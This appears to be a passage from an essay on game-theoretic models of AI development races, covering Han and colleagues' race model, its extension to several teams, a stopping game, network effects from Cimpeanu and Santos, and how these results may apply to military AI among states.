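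Adding players that copy their opponent's last move does not change these boundaries. An unsafe opponent gains a lead in the first round, and a player that then becomes unsafe can match its speed but never catch up. Copying does help in a long race, where the reward in each round matters more than the prize, particularly when outsiders rarely discover unsafe behaviour. Han and colleagues also conclude that some long races need more risk-taking. But their measure of welfare counts only the players' benefits, so this conclusion would not suit weapons that endanger other people.

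They report that the same pattern holds with more than two teams. But the number of teams still matters if the model's payoffs are extended to *N* teams that share the prize equally (this extension is not theirs). All the teams prefer mutual safety when *p* is above the same 33 per cent, but a team that alone abandons safety now takes the whole prize instead of one *N*th of it. Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium only if *p* is at least 1 − 1/(*Ns*), which is 87 per cent with five teams and 93 per cent with ten.

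The stopping game is less sensitive to the number of players. Its upper limit holds for any number of firms if all of them see every stop immediately, because the last active firm will want to stop and the others can count on that. But doubt grows with the number of rivals. A state that is 90 per cent sure of each of nine rivals, and treats them as independent, is only 39 per cent sure of all nine.

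The results can depend on who competes with whom as well as on how many compete. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran Han's race on networks of up to about 1,000 players. Giving every player the same number of neighbours changed very little. When a few players had many connections and most had few, unsafe development became rarer at almost every combination of risk and speed. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on the few well-connected players, whose behaviour others copy.

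Both results may apply poorly to states. Stafford and Trager object that Han's approach does not model strategic choice and relies on a kind of natural selection to eliminate unsafe developers. Military AI also has only a handful of leading competitors, too few for selection to work. Imitation is more plausible among the many smaller countries that get their drones and doctrine from a great power. These countries might keep people in control if their supplier did.
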